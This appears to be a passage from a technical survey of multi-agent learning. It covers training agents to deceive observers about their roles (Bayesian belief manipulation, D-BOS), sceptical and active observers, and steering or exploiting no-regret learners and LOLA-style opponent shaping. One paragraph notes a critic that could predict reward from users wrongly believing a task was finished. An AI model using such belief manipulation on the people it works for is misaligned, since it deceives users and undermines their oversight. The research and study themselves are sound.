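Reversing the sign of such a bonus produces an agent that hides what it knows. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) call their version Bayesian belief manipulation. The agent estimates how each action would change an observer's belief about the agent's role, and gets a bonus for actions that make its true role seem less likely.

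Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.4 to an agent being a spy. Spies take a certain action 20% of the time, and other agents take it 60% of the time. If the agent takes the action, the observer's new belief that it is a spy is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.44 = 0.18.

The action multiplies the observer's belief that the agent is a spy by 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45. The bonus is the negative natural logarithm of this factor, 0.79. Spies do something else 80% of the time, and others do so 40% of the time. If the agent does something else, the belief rises to 0.57 and the bonus is −0.36.

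A spy that takes the innocent-looking action 20% of the time, as observers expect, averages a bonus of −0.13. If it takes the action 60% of the time while observers still expect 20%, it averages 0.33. Once observers know about the change, they learn nothing from the action and the bonus is 0. A spy can average more than 0 only if observers are mistaken about how spies behave or what each spy can see.

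How an observer interprets an action depends a good deal on what the observer thinks the agent can see. If a soldier shoots towards a general it is supposed to protect, a bystander who knows that the soldier can see the general will conclude that the soldier means to hit him. A bystander who doesn't know the general is there may think nothing of it. The agent therefore has to estimate what the observer believes the agent has seen, which is a belief about a belief.

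Aitchison and colleagues built a game called Rescue the General to test the method. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and a green one cuts down trees. Blue and green soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on, and players can communicate only by moving and shooting. By the end of training, blue soldiers who faced a red soldier trained with the bonus gave an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 when there was no bonus. Guessing from the number of players on each team would have given 0.659. The deceived soldiers therefore seem to have done worse than if they had never watched anyone, although the margin of error of 0.08 makes this uncertain.

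Deceiving the blue team helped the red soldier only slightly. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 a win, and the improvement appeared only at the end of training. Red soldiers learned to deceive only when they got a bonus for it, while green soldiers learned to without one. The researchers suspect that blue soldiers became hostile to anyone who looked green because red soldiers were pretending to be green, so real green soldiers had to hide too.

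### Letting the task decide what to reveal

A fixed bonus for hiding is the same whether the observer is an enemy or an ally who would help if it recognised the agent, and it does not reflect how useful a change in belief will be several moves later. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, May 2026) introduces a method, D-BOS, that removes the bonus and lets the agent learn from the task's own rewards which of the observer's beliefs are useful to it.

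The agent keeps an estimate of what each observer believes about its role. To update an estimate, it uses the network that controls its behaviour, which can also calculate how likely an agent in any other role would be to take the same action. D-BOS writes Bayes' rule as

new belief = softmax(log-likelihoods + log of old belief).

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a role would take the action. Softmax exponentiates each number in a list and then scales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, the log-likelihoods sum to ln 0.2 + ln 0.4 = −2.53 for "spy" and ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 = −1.02 for "not a spy". Exponentiating these sums gives 0.08 and 0.36, and scaling gives 0.18 for "spy", as before.

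This form is easy to differentiate, so the program can calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would change the observer's belief. If spies took the innocent-looking action 22% of the time instead of 20%, the observer's belief after seeing it would rise from 0.182 to 0.196. The same proportional increase in the revealing action, from 80% to 88%, would raise the belief after that action from 0.571 to 0.595. Taking either action more often makes it look more typical of a spy, but the effect is larger for the revealing one. If a given drop in suspicion is always worth the same to the spy, the calculation shifts the spy's behaviour towards the innocent-looking action.

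A second network, the critic, determines whether lower suspicion helps the agent. It predicts how much reward the agent will go on to earn from what the agent sees and the estimated beliefs of every observer. It learns to do this from the rewards that followed similar situations in earlier games. If agents did better after others identified them, the critic gives those beliefs a high value and the agent learns to make its role plain, whereas if they did worse, the agent learns to hide its role.

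To look further ahead, the program takes k consecutive actions from a recorded game and applies the belief update k times. The critic then estimates the value of the final beliefs, and the program works backwards through the k updates to find how each part of its policy affected that value. The result is the k-step gradient, a list of small changes to the policy that should lead to more valuable beliefs. The program adds these changes to those from ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarding actions more frequent. An earlier method, LOLA, works backwards in a similar way, but through another agent's learning step instead of its beliefs.

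All this relies on the agent's estimates of what observers believe. Sane and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the estimates can become. Let ε be the largest error in any log-likelihood at any step, caused by misjudging what the observer thinks the agent can see. Applying k updates is the same as adding up k sets of log-likelihoods and applying softmax once, so the total error before softmax is at most kε. Softmax can at most double it. If the agent's estimate is correct at the start, then after k steps

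total error in the beliefs ≤ 2kε,

where the total adds up the errors for all roles. With ε = 0.05, this is at most 0.1 after one step and 0.5 after five. If there are two roles, each probability is then off by at most 0.05 and 0.25. Looking further ahead therefore has a price. The limit on the error in the gradient grows even faster, with the square of k, and is also larger when an observer is nearly certain of something.

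The theorem compares the agent's estimates with the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian observer who knows how each role behaves. It does not limit how far those estimates can be from the beliefs of an observer who reasons differently.

### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary reinforcement learning and with the fixed deception bonus in three games. Avalon is a social deduction game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. Their version of Rescue the General has the same teams as the original. In the coin game, an agent that is secretly selfish or altruistic collects coins alongside three observers. The table gives average results, with standard errors, for the agent that hides its role.

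| Training method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue the General, win rate | Coin game, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Fixed deception bonus | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
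| D-BOS, 1 step, separate model for each observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate model for each observer | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

The clearest gain came from modelling each observer separately in Avalon. In the simpler versions, the agent assumes that all observers interpret its actions from its own viewpoint. With separate models, it predicts what each observer sees, which matters to a spy with one ally and three opponents. All six training runs with separate models ended with higher win rates than any of the three ordinary runs. Looking three steps ahead instead of one brought no further improvement, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the observers better.

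The other differences are less certain. In Avalon, D-BOS with a shared viewpoint did better than ordinary training, but the gap was only about as large as chance could produce. The fixed bonus had a low average win rate, but its three runs gave 0.44, 0.15 and 0.14, and the first beat every ordinary run. Sane and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for hiding at every step behaves so cautiously that others notice. In Rescue the General, they found that the bonus lowered the red soldier's win rate, whereas Aitchison and colleagues had found that it slightly raised the soldier's score. The two teams trained and tested their agents differently, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

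In Rescue the General, the advantage of three-step D-BOS over ordinary training was smaller than its standard error, and performance eventually fell during training under every method. The theorem would lead us to expect the drop at five steps if errors build up. But in the coin game, five steps gave the only improvement, which was also smaller than its standard error. The agent's role in that game changes every 30 moves, which leaves observers little time to form a belief worth influencing.

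The agents also trained alongside the opponents they were tested against. An agent may have learned to exploit habits specific to those opponents, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether its strategies would work on others. The table shows only how well the agent that hides its role did. D-BOS can in principle teach an agent to reveal a cooperative role, but these results provide little evidence about whether observers would benefit.

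These programs explicitly represent the beliefs an agent is trying to produce, so a developer can give the critic different beliefs and compare the rewards it predicts. If it predicts higher rewards whenever users wrongly think an agent has finished a task, the developer has some warning before the agent acts on that prediction.

### Observers that expect deception

The observers in these methods mostly take actions at face value. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) study what happens when observers also reason about why an agent acts as it does. They use interactive POMDPs to simulate a buyer and a seller who reason about each other at different levels.

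The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, which reduces the buyer's payoff by the distance walked. The seller sees this choice and sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer then buys one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values. The levels in this study start at −1.

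| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Chooses the better fruit at each stage and ignores the seller |
| 0 | Seller | Takes the buyer's first choice at face value |
| 1 | Buyer | Takes a very close fruit even if it dislikes it |
| 2 | Seller | Learns nothing when the buyer takes a very close fruit |
| 3 | Buyer | Bluffs in nearly the same way as level 1 |

Suppose the buyer values oranges at 9.5 and apples at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The level-0 seller infers that the buyer values oranges at 9 or more and charges almost 9 for the next one, so the buyer gains about 1 in total. A level-1 buyer takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller then knows little about the buyer's tastes and prices both fruits at around 5, so the buyer can buy an orange at that price and gain about 4 overall.

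The level-2 seller expects this trick and keeps both prices about equal when the buyer takes a very close fruit. When the buyer walks to the farther fruit, the seller treats that as strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, since a bluffing buyer would walk that far only for a fruit it liked very much. The level-3 buyer therefore has few new ways to deceive the seller, but it can't stop bluffing, because the seller would then overcharge it for the fruit it prefers. The firm in the signal-jamming model similarly could not return to normal prices, because its rival had allowed for the deception.

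In the simulation, the buyer's deception and the seller's suspicion both follow from maximising ordinary payoffs while modelling the other side. Neither behaviour is rewarded directly. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind produces deception when the agents' interests conflict, not by itself. In a shared task, the same reasoning could lead an agent to make its intentions clear.

### What scepticism costs

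Scepticism protects an observer from bluffing agents, but it also makes honest agents harder to believe. In the trust example, where selfish agents helped 30% of the time, a helpful act raised the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.75, enough for it to trust the agent. A sceptic who assumes that selfish agents help 80% of the time raises its belief only to 0.53 and needs to see four helpful acts in a row before it trusts the agent. If it assumes 90%, no number of helpful acts will earn its trust. If the true figure is 30%, cooperative agents have to help more often before the sceptic trusts them, and the sceptic misses gains it could safely have had.

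The sceptic can also be the one who loses most. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, both get nothing for that round. Some senders make random offers. Others start by offering nothing and raise their offer only after a rejection.

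A receiver that takes offers at face value can usually identify a simple sender from its first offer. It then rejects offers until they are high enough. If it thinks the sender is random, it accepts any offer above its minimum, because rejecting one offer would not change the next. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer to look random, then offering as little as possible. A receiver one level higher recognizes this strategy and rejects low offers, pretending to be harder to satisfy than it is.

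The same receiver does badly against senders that are not trying to deceive it. It takes about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the less sophisticated receiver, because random offers might be part of a trick. Its mistake with simple senders costs it more. It has no model of a simple sender, so it misreads the low offers as random and accepts most of them. The sender would have offered more after a rejection, but the receiver rarely rejects anything and so never discovers this, and the sender keeps more of the money.

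The problem arises partly because each agent in this hierarchy assumes the other reasons exactly one level below it, except that a sender may also be random. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition allows an agent to give some probability to every lower level. A receiver that did this could recognise a simple sender. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes a different defence, in which an agent looks for anomalies in the other's behaviour to limit deception by agents that reason more deeply than it does.

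### Observers that act to learn more

The sceptical receiver could also have tested the sender by rejecting one low offer. It would have given up very little, and the next offer would have shown whether the sender responds to rejection. An observer can produce evidence instead of waiting for it by doing something that makes different types of agent behave differently.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of observer. In one example, an agent is walking to one of two goals, and the observer can place a single monitor that detects whether the agent passes a certain spot. The observer learns more by monitoring a spot on the way to only one goal than a spot on the way to both, even though the agent will almost certainly pass the shared spot.

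Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and an agent passes the second spot 80% of the time if it is heading for the green goal and 10% if it is heading for the purple one. If the monitor detects the agent, the observer's belief in the green goal rises from 0.5 to 0.89. The observer also learns from the absence of a detection, which lowers that belief from 0.5 to 0.18.

In one general method, the observer keeps a joint belief about where the agent is and where it is going. The observer then simulates many sequences of its own actions to find those that should reduce its uncertainty fastest. In tests on a grid, observers using this method identified goals much better than passive ones. The method did about as well as a strong rule designed for that task.

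Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent does not know anyone is watching. An agent that knew about the monitor could walk around it. If agents heading for the green goal avoided the monitor half the times they would otherwise have passed it, they would pass it only 40% of the time, and its silence should lower the observer's belief in the green goal only to 0.4. An observer that did not allow for this would lower its belief to 0.18, so the agent could mislead it by avoiding the monitor.

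## Steering an opponent that learns from past play

Some learners favour whichever actions have earned them high rewards. Unlike the observers in the last section, they don't try to work out what kind of agent they are dealing with, but an agent can still steer them by changing which of their actions earn high rewards.

People steer opponents who learn from past play, a practice that the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong described in 2002 as "strategic teaching". In their model, some players only adapt to past results. More sophisticated players foresee this and choose actions that lead the others to adapt in ways that benefit the teacher. The model predicted behaviour in repeated trust experiments better than a version of the type-based reputation models did.

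### Regret

Suppose an acting agent and a learner play the same game for T rounds. In round t they choose actions aₜ and bₜ, and the learner gets u(aₜ, bₜ). Afterwards, the learner can work out what it would have earned by choosing a single action b in every round. Its regret is the gap between the best of these totals and what it actually earned:

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

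A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the other agent does.

A standard example is multiplicative weights. The score of an action is the total it would have earned so far, and the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × score), where η is the learning rate. With two actions and η = 0.1, the learner chooses the better one 73% of the time when it is 10 points ahead and over 99% of the time when it is 50 points ahead. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an upper bound of 2√(ln k / T) on this rule's average regret over T rounds, with k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.017.

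A learner needs this randomness to guarantee no regret. Fictitious play, which always picks the action with the highest score, does not have that guarantee. An opponent that predicts each choice can hold the learner's payoff to 0 in every round, even though playing either of two actions in every round would have earned 1 about half the time.

Multiplicative weights also belongs to a class of learners called mean-based, which rarely choose an action with a poor overall record. Formally, there is a small number γ, shrinking to zero as T grows, such that

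if score(i) < score(j) − γT, the learner chooses i with probability at most γ.

The regret formula treats the other agent's actions as fixed, although in repeated play they may depend on what the learner did earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 per round, far more than it could get by always defecting. But the formula counts defection as earning 5 per round, as if the partner would have kept cooperating, so the learner's average regret is 2. Each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret about not always defecting, whatever the partner does. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round of a long game, and no partner can teach it to cooperate by rewarding cooperation.

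### The Stackelberg payoff without a commitment

In Conitzer's game, the acting agent had to bind itself visibly to a mixed strategy to get its Stackelberg payoff. Against a no-regret learner, it can just keep playing the mixture. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that this secures an average payoff as close to the Stackelberg payoff V as the agent likes, if the game is long enough and the learner has no weakly dominated action. (An action is weakly dominated if some other action or mixture does at least as well whatever the agent does.)

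Let b be the learner's best response to the Stackelberg mixture. The learner may be indifferent between b and an action that is worse for the agent, so the agent adjusts its mixture slightly to make b strictly better. Because b is not weakly dominated, there is some other mixture against which b beats every alternative by at least a positive amount κ. The agent plays this other mixture with a small probability δ and the Stackelberg mixture the rest of the time. Now b beats every alternative by at least δκ, so each round in which the learner chooses something else adds at least δκ to its regret. This gives

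number of rounds without b ≤ regret / (δκ).

Since regret grows more slowly than T, these rounds become a negligible share of the game. In the remaining rounds the agent gets V minus a small loss proportional to δ.

In Conitzer's game, the learner is indifferent between L and R when the agent plays U and D equally often. Suppose the agent plays D 60% of the time, so that R earns the learner 0.2 more per round than L on average. If the learner's average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.017, it can choose L in at most about 8% of them. The agent gets 2.4 on average when the learner chooses R and 0.4 when it chooses L, so it averages at least 2.23 overall, compared with 1 if it had no influence over the learner. The learner's average falls from 1 to about 0.6.

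Playing D only 51% of the time would bring the agent closer to the limit of 2.5 in a very long game. But R would then be better than L for the learner by only 0.02, so the same regret bound would allow the learner to choose L in 83% of the 10,000 rounds.

The reputation bound of Levine and Fudenberg gave a patient agent a similar guarantee, but only if observers thought the agent might be committed to one action. The guarantee here does not require the learner to believe this. It fails, however, if the learner's best response is weakly dominated, because the learner can then choose the dominating action forever without regret.

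### Earning more than the Stackelberg payoff

An agent that changes its behaviour during the game can sometimes do better than any fixed mixture. Deng and colleagues show this with the game below, which lists the agent's payoff first. The entry 0.1 stands for a small positive number, which they make smaller for longer games.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
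| Agent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the agent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses. The Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

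Suppose the agent plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner always chooses the action with the highest score. Hartline tracks the scores under the same plan.

| Stage | Learner plays | Score of Left | Score of Mid | Score of Right | Agent's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
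| After 50 rounds of Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 450 more rounds of Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Once the agent switches to Bottom, Mid is the learner's best action. But Mid has a score of −500 from the first half of the game, and it takes 500 rounds to recover. Meanwhile Left loses its small lead and the learner moves to Right, which earns the agent 2 per round until the end.

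The agent averages 0.9, and this approaches 1 as the small payoff of 0.1 shrinks. A learner using multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 would switch more gradually, so the agent would average about 0.73 over the same 1,000 rounds. The learner would still end up close to 0.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Whether the agent has gained at the learner's expense depends on what the result is compared with. If the agent had mixed Top and Bottom equally, both would have averaged about 0. If it had always played Top, it would have averaged 0 and the learner 0.1. Compared with either case, the agent gains 0.9 while the learner loses little or nothing. But the learner could have earned 450 by playing Mid instead of Right in the last 450 rounds.

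Other learners lose much more. Deng and colleagues build on 2018 work by Mark Braverman and others, who found that a seller can extract almost the whole value of a trade from a buyer that uses a mean-based rule, even though this buyer also has no regret.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to compute the highest average payoff an agent can get against any no-regret learner. The method maximises the agent's payoff over all combinations of play that leave the learner without regret, which is a linear program and easy to solve. In the game above, the maximum is about 1.05, so a single switch from Top to Bottom already earns most of it. In other games, the agent cannot reach the maximum against any mean-based learner, because the learner would have to choose dominated actions.

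### Learners that resist

The learner in the example could have spotted its mistake by asking a more detailed question about its past. Ordinary regret compares its play with one action used throughout. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action:

swap regret = max over f of Σ [u(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where f is any rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. The rule "play Mid whenever you played Right" would have gained the learner 450, so its average swap regret was 0.45. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this average close to zero in a long game.

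Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff, V, against a learner with low swap regret, apart from an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer. Over the rounds where the learner chose a particular action, say Right, the agent's play averages out to some mixture of its own actions. If Right were clearly not a best response to that mixture, the learner would have gained by replacing it with another action in those rounds, and its swap regret would be large. So each action the learner uses often must be nearly a best response to the agent's mixture in those rounds. By definition, the agent can't get more than V from a mixture and a best response to it, so its average over all rounds is at most about V.

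A learner can achieve this with a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which runs one no-regret algorithm for each of the learner's actions. Each algorithm learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner chose that algorithm's action. Hartline explains why the plan above fails against this learner. When the learner moves from Left to Right, the algorithm responsible for Right has little history. Mid earns 1 per round against Bottom, so the algorithm recommends Mid almost at once, and the agent starts losing 2 per round.

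Any no-regret learner has the same protection in two kinds of game. In the first, the learner has only two actions, so a replacement rule can change every play to the first action, change every play to the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so a learner with no ordinary regret also has no swap regret. The second kind is a constant-sum game, where whatever the agent gains, the learner loses. A no-regret learner does nearly as well there as the best fixed response to the agent's average behaviour, which limits the agent to V.

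A learner may have to play for a long time before it gets this protection. In Hartline's example, the agent's Stackelberg payoff is 0, but it earns 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that slightly lowers the learner's own payoff. If the mistake lowers that payoff by 0.1, a learner with an average swap regret of 0.03 can make it in 30% of rounds, which gives the agent an average of 0.3. Hartline also notes that learners need stronger guarantees than no swap regret in games with private information or several moves per round.

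Brown and colleagues consider agents that choose their learning algorithms before a long game begins. Suppose two agents both choose no-swap-regret algorithms to protect themselves from being steered. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would gain by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, the fixed strategy that does best when the opponent responds optimally to it. An agent that expects to face a no-swap-regret learner therefore often has a reason to commit to a strategy instead of learning.

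### When the agent does not know the learner's payoffs

So far the agent has known what the learner wants. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that the agent can't, in general, find this out by playing. Their proof uses two versions of a game that differ only in the learner's payoffs when the agent plays Up. In the table, the small number in their example is 0.1.

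| Agent, learner | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff, version 1 | Learner's payoff, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In version 1, Right is always better for the learner, so the agent's best option is to play Down and earn 0.1. In version 2, the agent can play Up slightly more than half the time, which makes Left the learner's best response and earns the agent almost 0.5.

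Suppose the learner starts by playing Right. As long as the agent mostly plays Down, Right is the best response in both versions, so the agent can't tell which version it is in. To find out, the agent would have to play Up often enough, and for long enough, that sticking with Right would cause a version 2 learner substantial regret. But an agent that does well in version 1 can play Up in only a vanishing share of rounds. A learner designed with the agent's algorithm in mind can keep playing Right despite that much experimentation, and the agent ends up with 0.1 in version 2 instead of almost 0.5. If the agent experiments more than expected, the learner switches to a standard no-regret rule, so it remains no-regret against every opponent.

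An agent that knew the learner's payoffs could steer the learner in either version, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is learning those payoffs. The agent needs only a good enough estimate of which mixtures lead to which best responses, provided it can get this estimate in a vanishing share of the rounds. It does not need the exact payoffs, because multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the agent's action, leaves the learner's best responses unchanged. Once it has the estimate, the agent picks a mixture safely inside the region where the learner prefers the desired action, much as it played D 60% of the time in Conitzer's game.

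Some learners reveal enough about their payoffs for an agent to steer them. One kind has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to the agent's last move. If the agent also has two actions, it can use binary search to find the mixture of them that makes the learner indifferent, and ten informative responses narrow this to a range about a thousandth wide. Another kind uses stochastic mirror ascent, with a step size and update formula that the agent knows. The agent can repeat each of its actions and estimate the payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. In both cases the agent must see the learner's probabilities, not just its actions.

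Brown and colleagues had reached a more favourable result in 2023, under stronger assumptions. Their learner must keep its regret low throughout the game, not just at the end, so it must eventually respond to a long experiment. They also assume that no best response is so rare that the agent would struggle to find it. The agent can then learn its Stackelberg strategy against any such learner, but it may need an exponential number of rounds. A learner that gives all past rounds equal weight responds to a new mixture only after that mixture dominates the record. If every test had to last nine times as long as all the play before it, ten tests would take about ten billion rounds. Learners that adapt quickly to recent play reveal their best responses much sooner. Long memory, which let the agent exploit the learner in the three-action game, can therefore also slow the agent's discovery of a learner's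 payoffs.

### When the agent knows everything but cannot compute the best plan

Deng and colleagues treat steering a mean-based learner as a control problem for an agent that knows both players' payoffs and the exact learning rule. The learner's scores are a position in space. Each of the agent's actions moves that position in a certain direction, and the region it is in determines what the learner plays next. Deng and colleagues did not find an efficient way to compute the most profitable route for the agent.

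In general, there is probably no efficient way to compute the best plan for steering a learner. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied learners that use multiplicative weights. They proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm always gets within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan. Their proof shows that a version of the travelling salesman problem can be rewritten as a steering problem. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the result to every deterministic mean-based rule whose γ shrinks fast enough. Their result holds even if the agent may randomise in every round and only has to match the best plan that doesn't randomise.

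The proof starts from another hard problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no two are linked. In the steering game, the agent can "activate" or "harvest" each point, and it earns something only when it harvests a point while the learner plays the action matching that point. The learner also has an "alarm" action for every link.

With one choice of scale, a long set-up phase brings every matching action to a score of −100 and every alarm to −150, while a neutral action stays at 0. Activating a point for 150 rounds raises its matching action to 50. The learner now prefers that action, and the agent can exploit the point for about 50 rounds, earning roughly 1 per round, until the score falls back to 0. Activating a point also adds 150 to the alarm on each of its links, which brings those alarms to 0 and does no harm. But if the agent later activates a linked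 point, the alarm between them reaches 150, so the learner plays the alarm instead of the matching action and the agent earns nothing from the second point. A highly profitable plan therefore has to activate a large set of points, no two of which are linked, and an efficient way to find such plans would solve the original problem well enough to imply P = NP.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out a steering agent finding good plans in many other games. The proof uses specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. A small game played for a long time can be easy, as the three-action example shows. The proof also depends on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to them would make good plans easier to find.

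An agent that knows the payoffs can still secure the Stackelberg payoff easily, by solving one small linear program for each of the learner's actions to find the right mixture. Maximising the extra gain from changing behaviour over time is hard in general, but Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for auctions, contracts and persuasion, for some games with two actions per player, and for learners with a short memory. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games the agent can choose its best action against the learner's current probabilities, and its total payoff will fall short of the best plan's by no more than the learner's regret.

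A learner would be unwise to rely for protection on the difficulty of computing the best plan against it. The hardness results only rule out a method that comes close to the best plan in every game. An agent can still profit from a plan that is far from the best, and it may find one by trial and error, which is how researchers train neural networks to shape other learners. Low swap regret, by contrast, limits what an agent can gain in an ordinary repeated game, however much computing power the agent has.

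## Training agents to shape how others learn

Theorists who knew the learner's rule worked out the steering plans in the last section by hand. An agent can also discover such plans through training. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses or trains its behaviour to influence how other agents learn. Researchers use the word "opponent" even when both agents would gain by cooperating. They have tested most opponent-shaping methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents that ignore each other's learning usually end up defecting.

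### Looking one learning step ahead

The usual target of shaping is a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Each episode is a game of many rounds, and after it the learner makes a small change to its policy that would have raised its payoff over the whole episode. Its calculation includes the opponent's reactions to its moves, so the opponent can teach it to cooperate by rewarding cooperation. This teaching doesn't work on the no-regret learners in the last section.

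Two naive learners rarely teach each other to cooperate, because returning cooperation lowers an agent's immediate reward and each agent ignores its effect on what the other learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method that accounts for this effect in the agent's own learning update.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. As a simplified example, suppose agent 1 repays cooperation with probability r and never cooperates after a defection, while agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Over a long episode, their average payoffs are

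V₁ = −2 + 2y − ry and V₂ = −2 − y + 2ry.

A naive agent 1 would consider only the direct effect of r on its own payoff, which is −y, and would lower r. A LOLA agent changes r in proportion to

∂V₁/∂r + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂r∂y,

where η is the size of agent 2's learning steps. The last factor is the amount by which a rise in r increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate, which is 2 here. The factor before it is agent 1's gain when agent 2 cooperates more, which is 2 − r. If r, y and η are all 0.5, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1, so agent 1 raises r. The table shows what happens if agent 1 has a step size of 0.1 and agent 2 then takes one naive step.

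| Agent 1's update | r | y after agent 2's step | Agent 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.25 |
| Naive | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.30 |
| LOLA | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.16 |

The naive update does help agent 1 at first, raising its payoff to about −1.23, but agent 2 then learns to cooperate less.

In the experiments, a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipated a LOLA learner's update instead of a naive learner's. It scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent would have scored in its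 place.

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's policy, payoffs and learning rule to calculate its update. It can estimate the policy from the opponent's moves, but then it shapes the opponent's learning less well. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents that knew each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them.

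The assumption about the learning rule causes more trouble, because when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Chicken, a game about two drivers heading towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents soon learn to go straight to make their opponent swerve, and when they played each other, they averaged −85.96.

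### Extortion strategies

Tit-for-tat gives both players nearly the same payoff. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can do better than its opponent, and better than mutual cooperation, if the opponent adapts. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does, by using certain strategies that depend only on the previous round.

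With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let X be the extorter's average payoff and Y the opponent's. An extorter with a factor of 3 enforces

X − 1 = 3(Y − 1).

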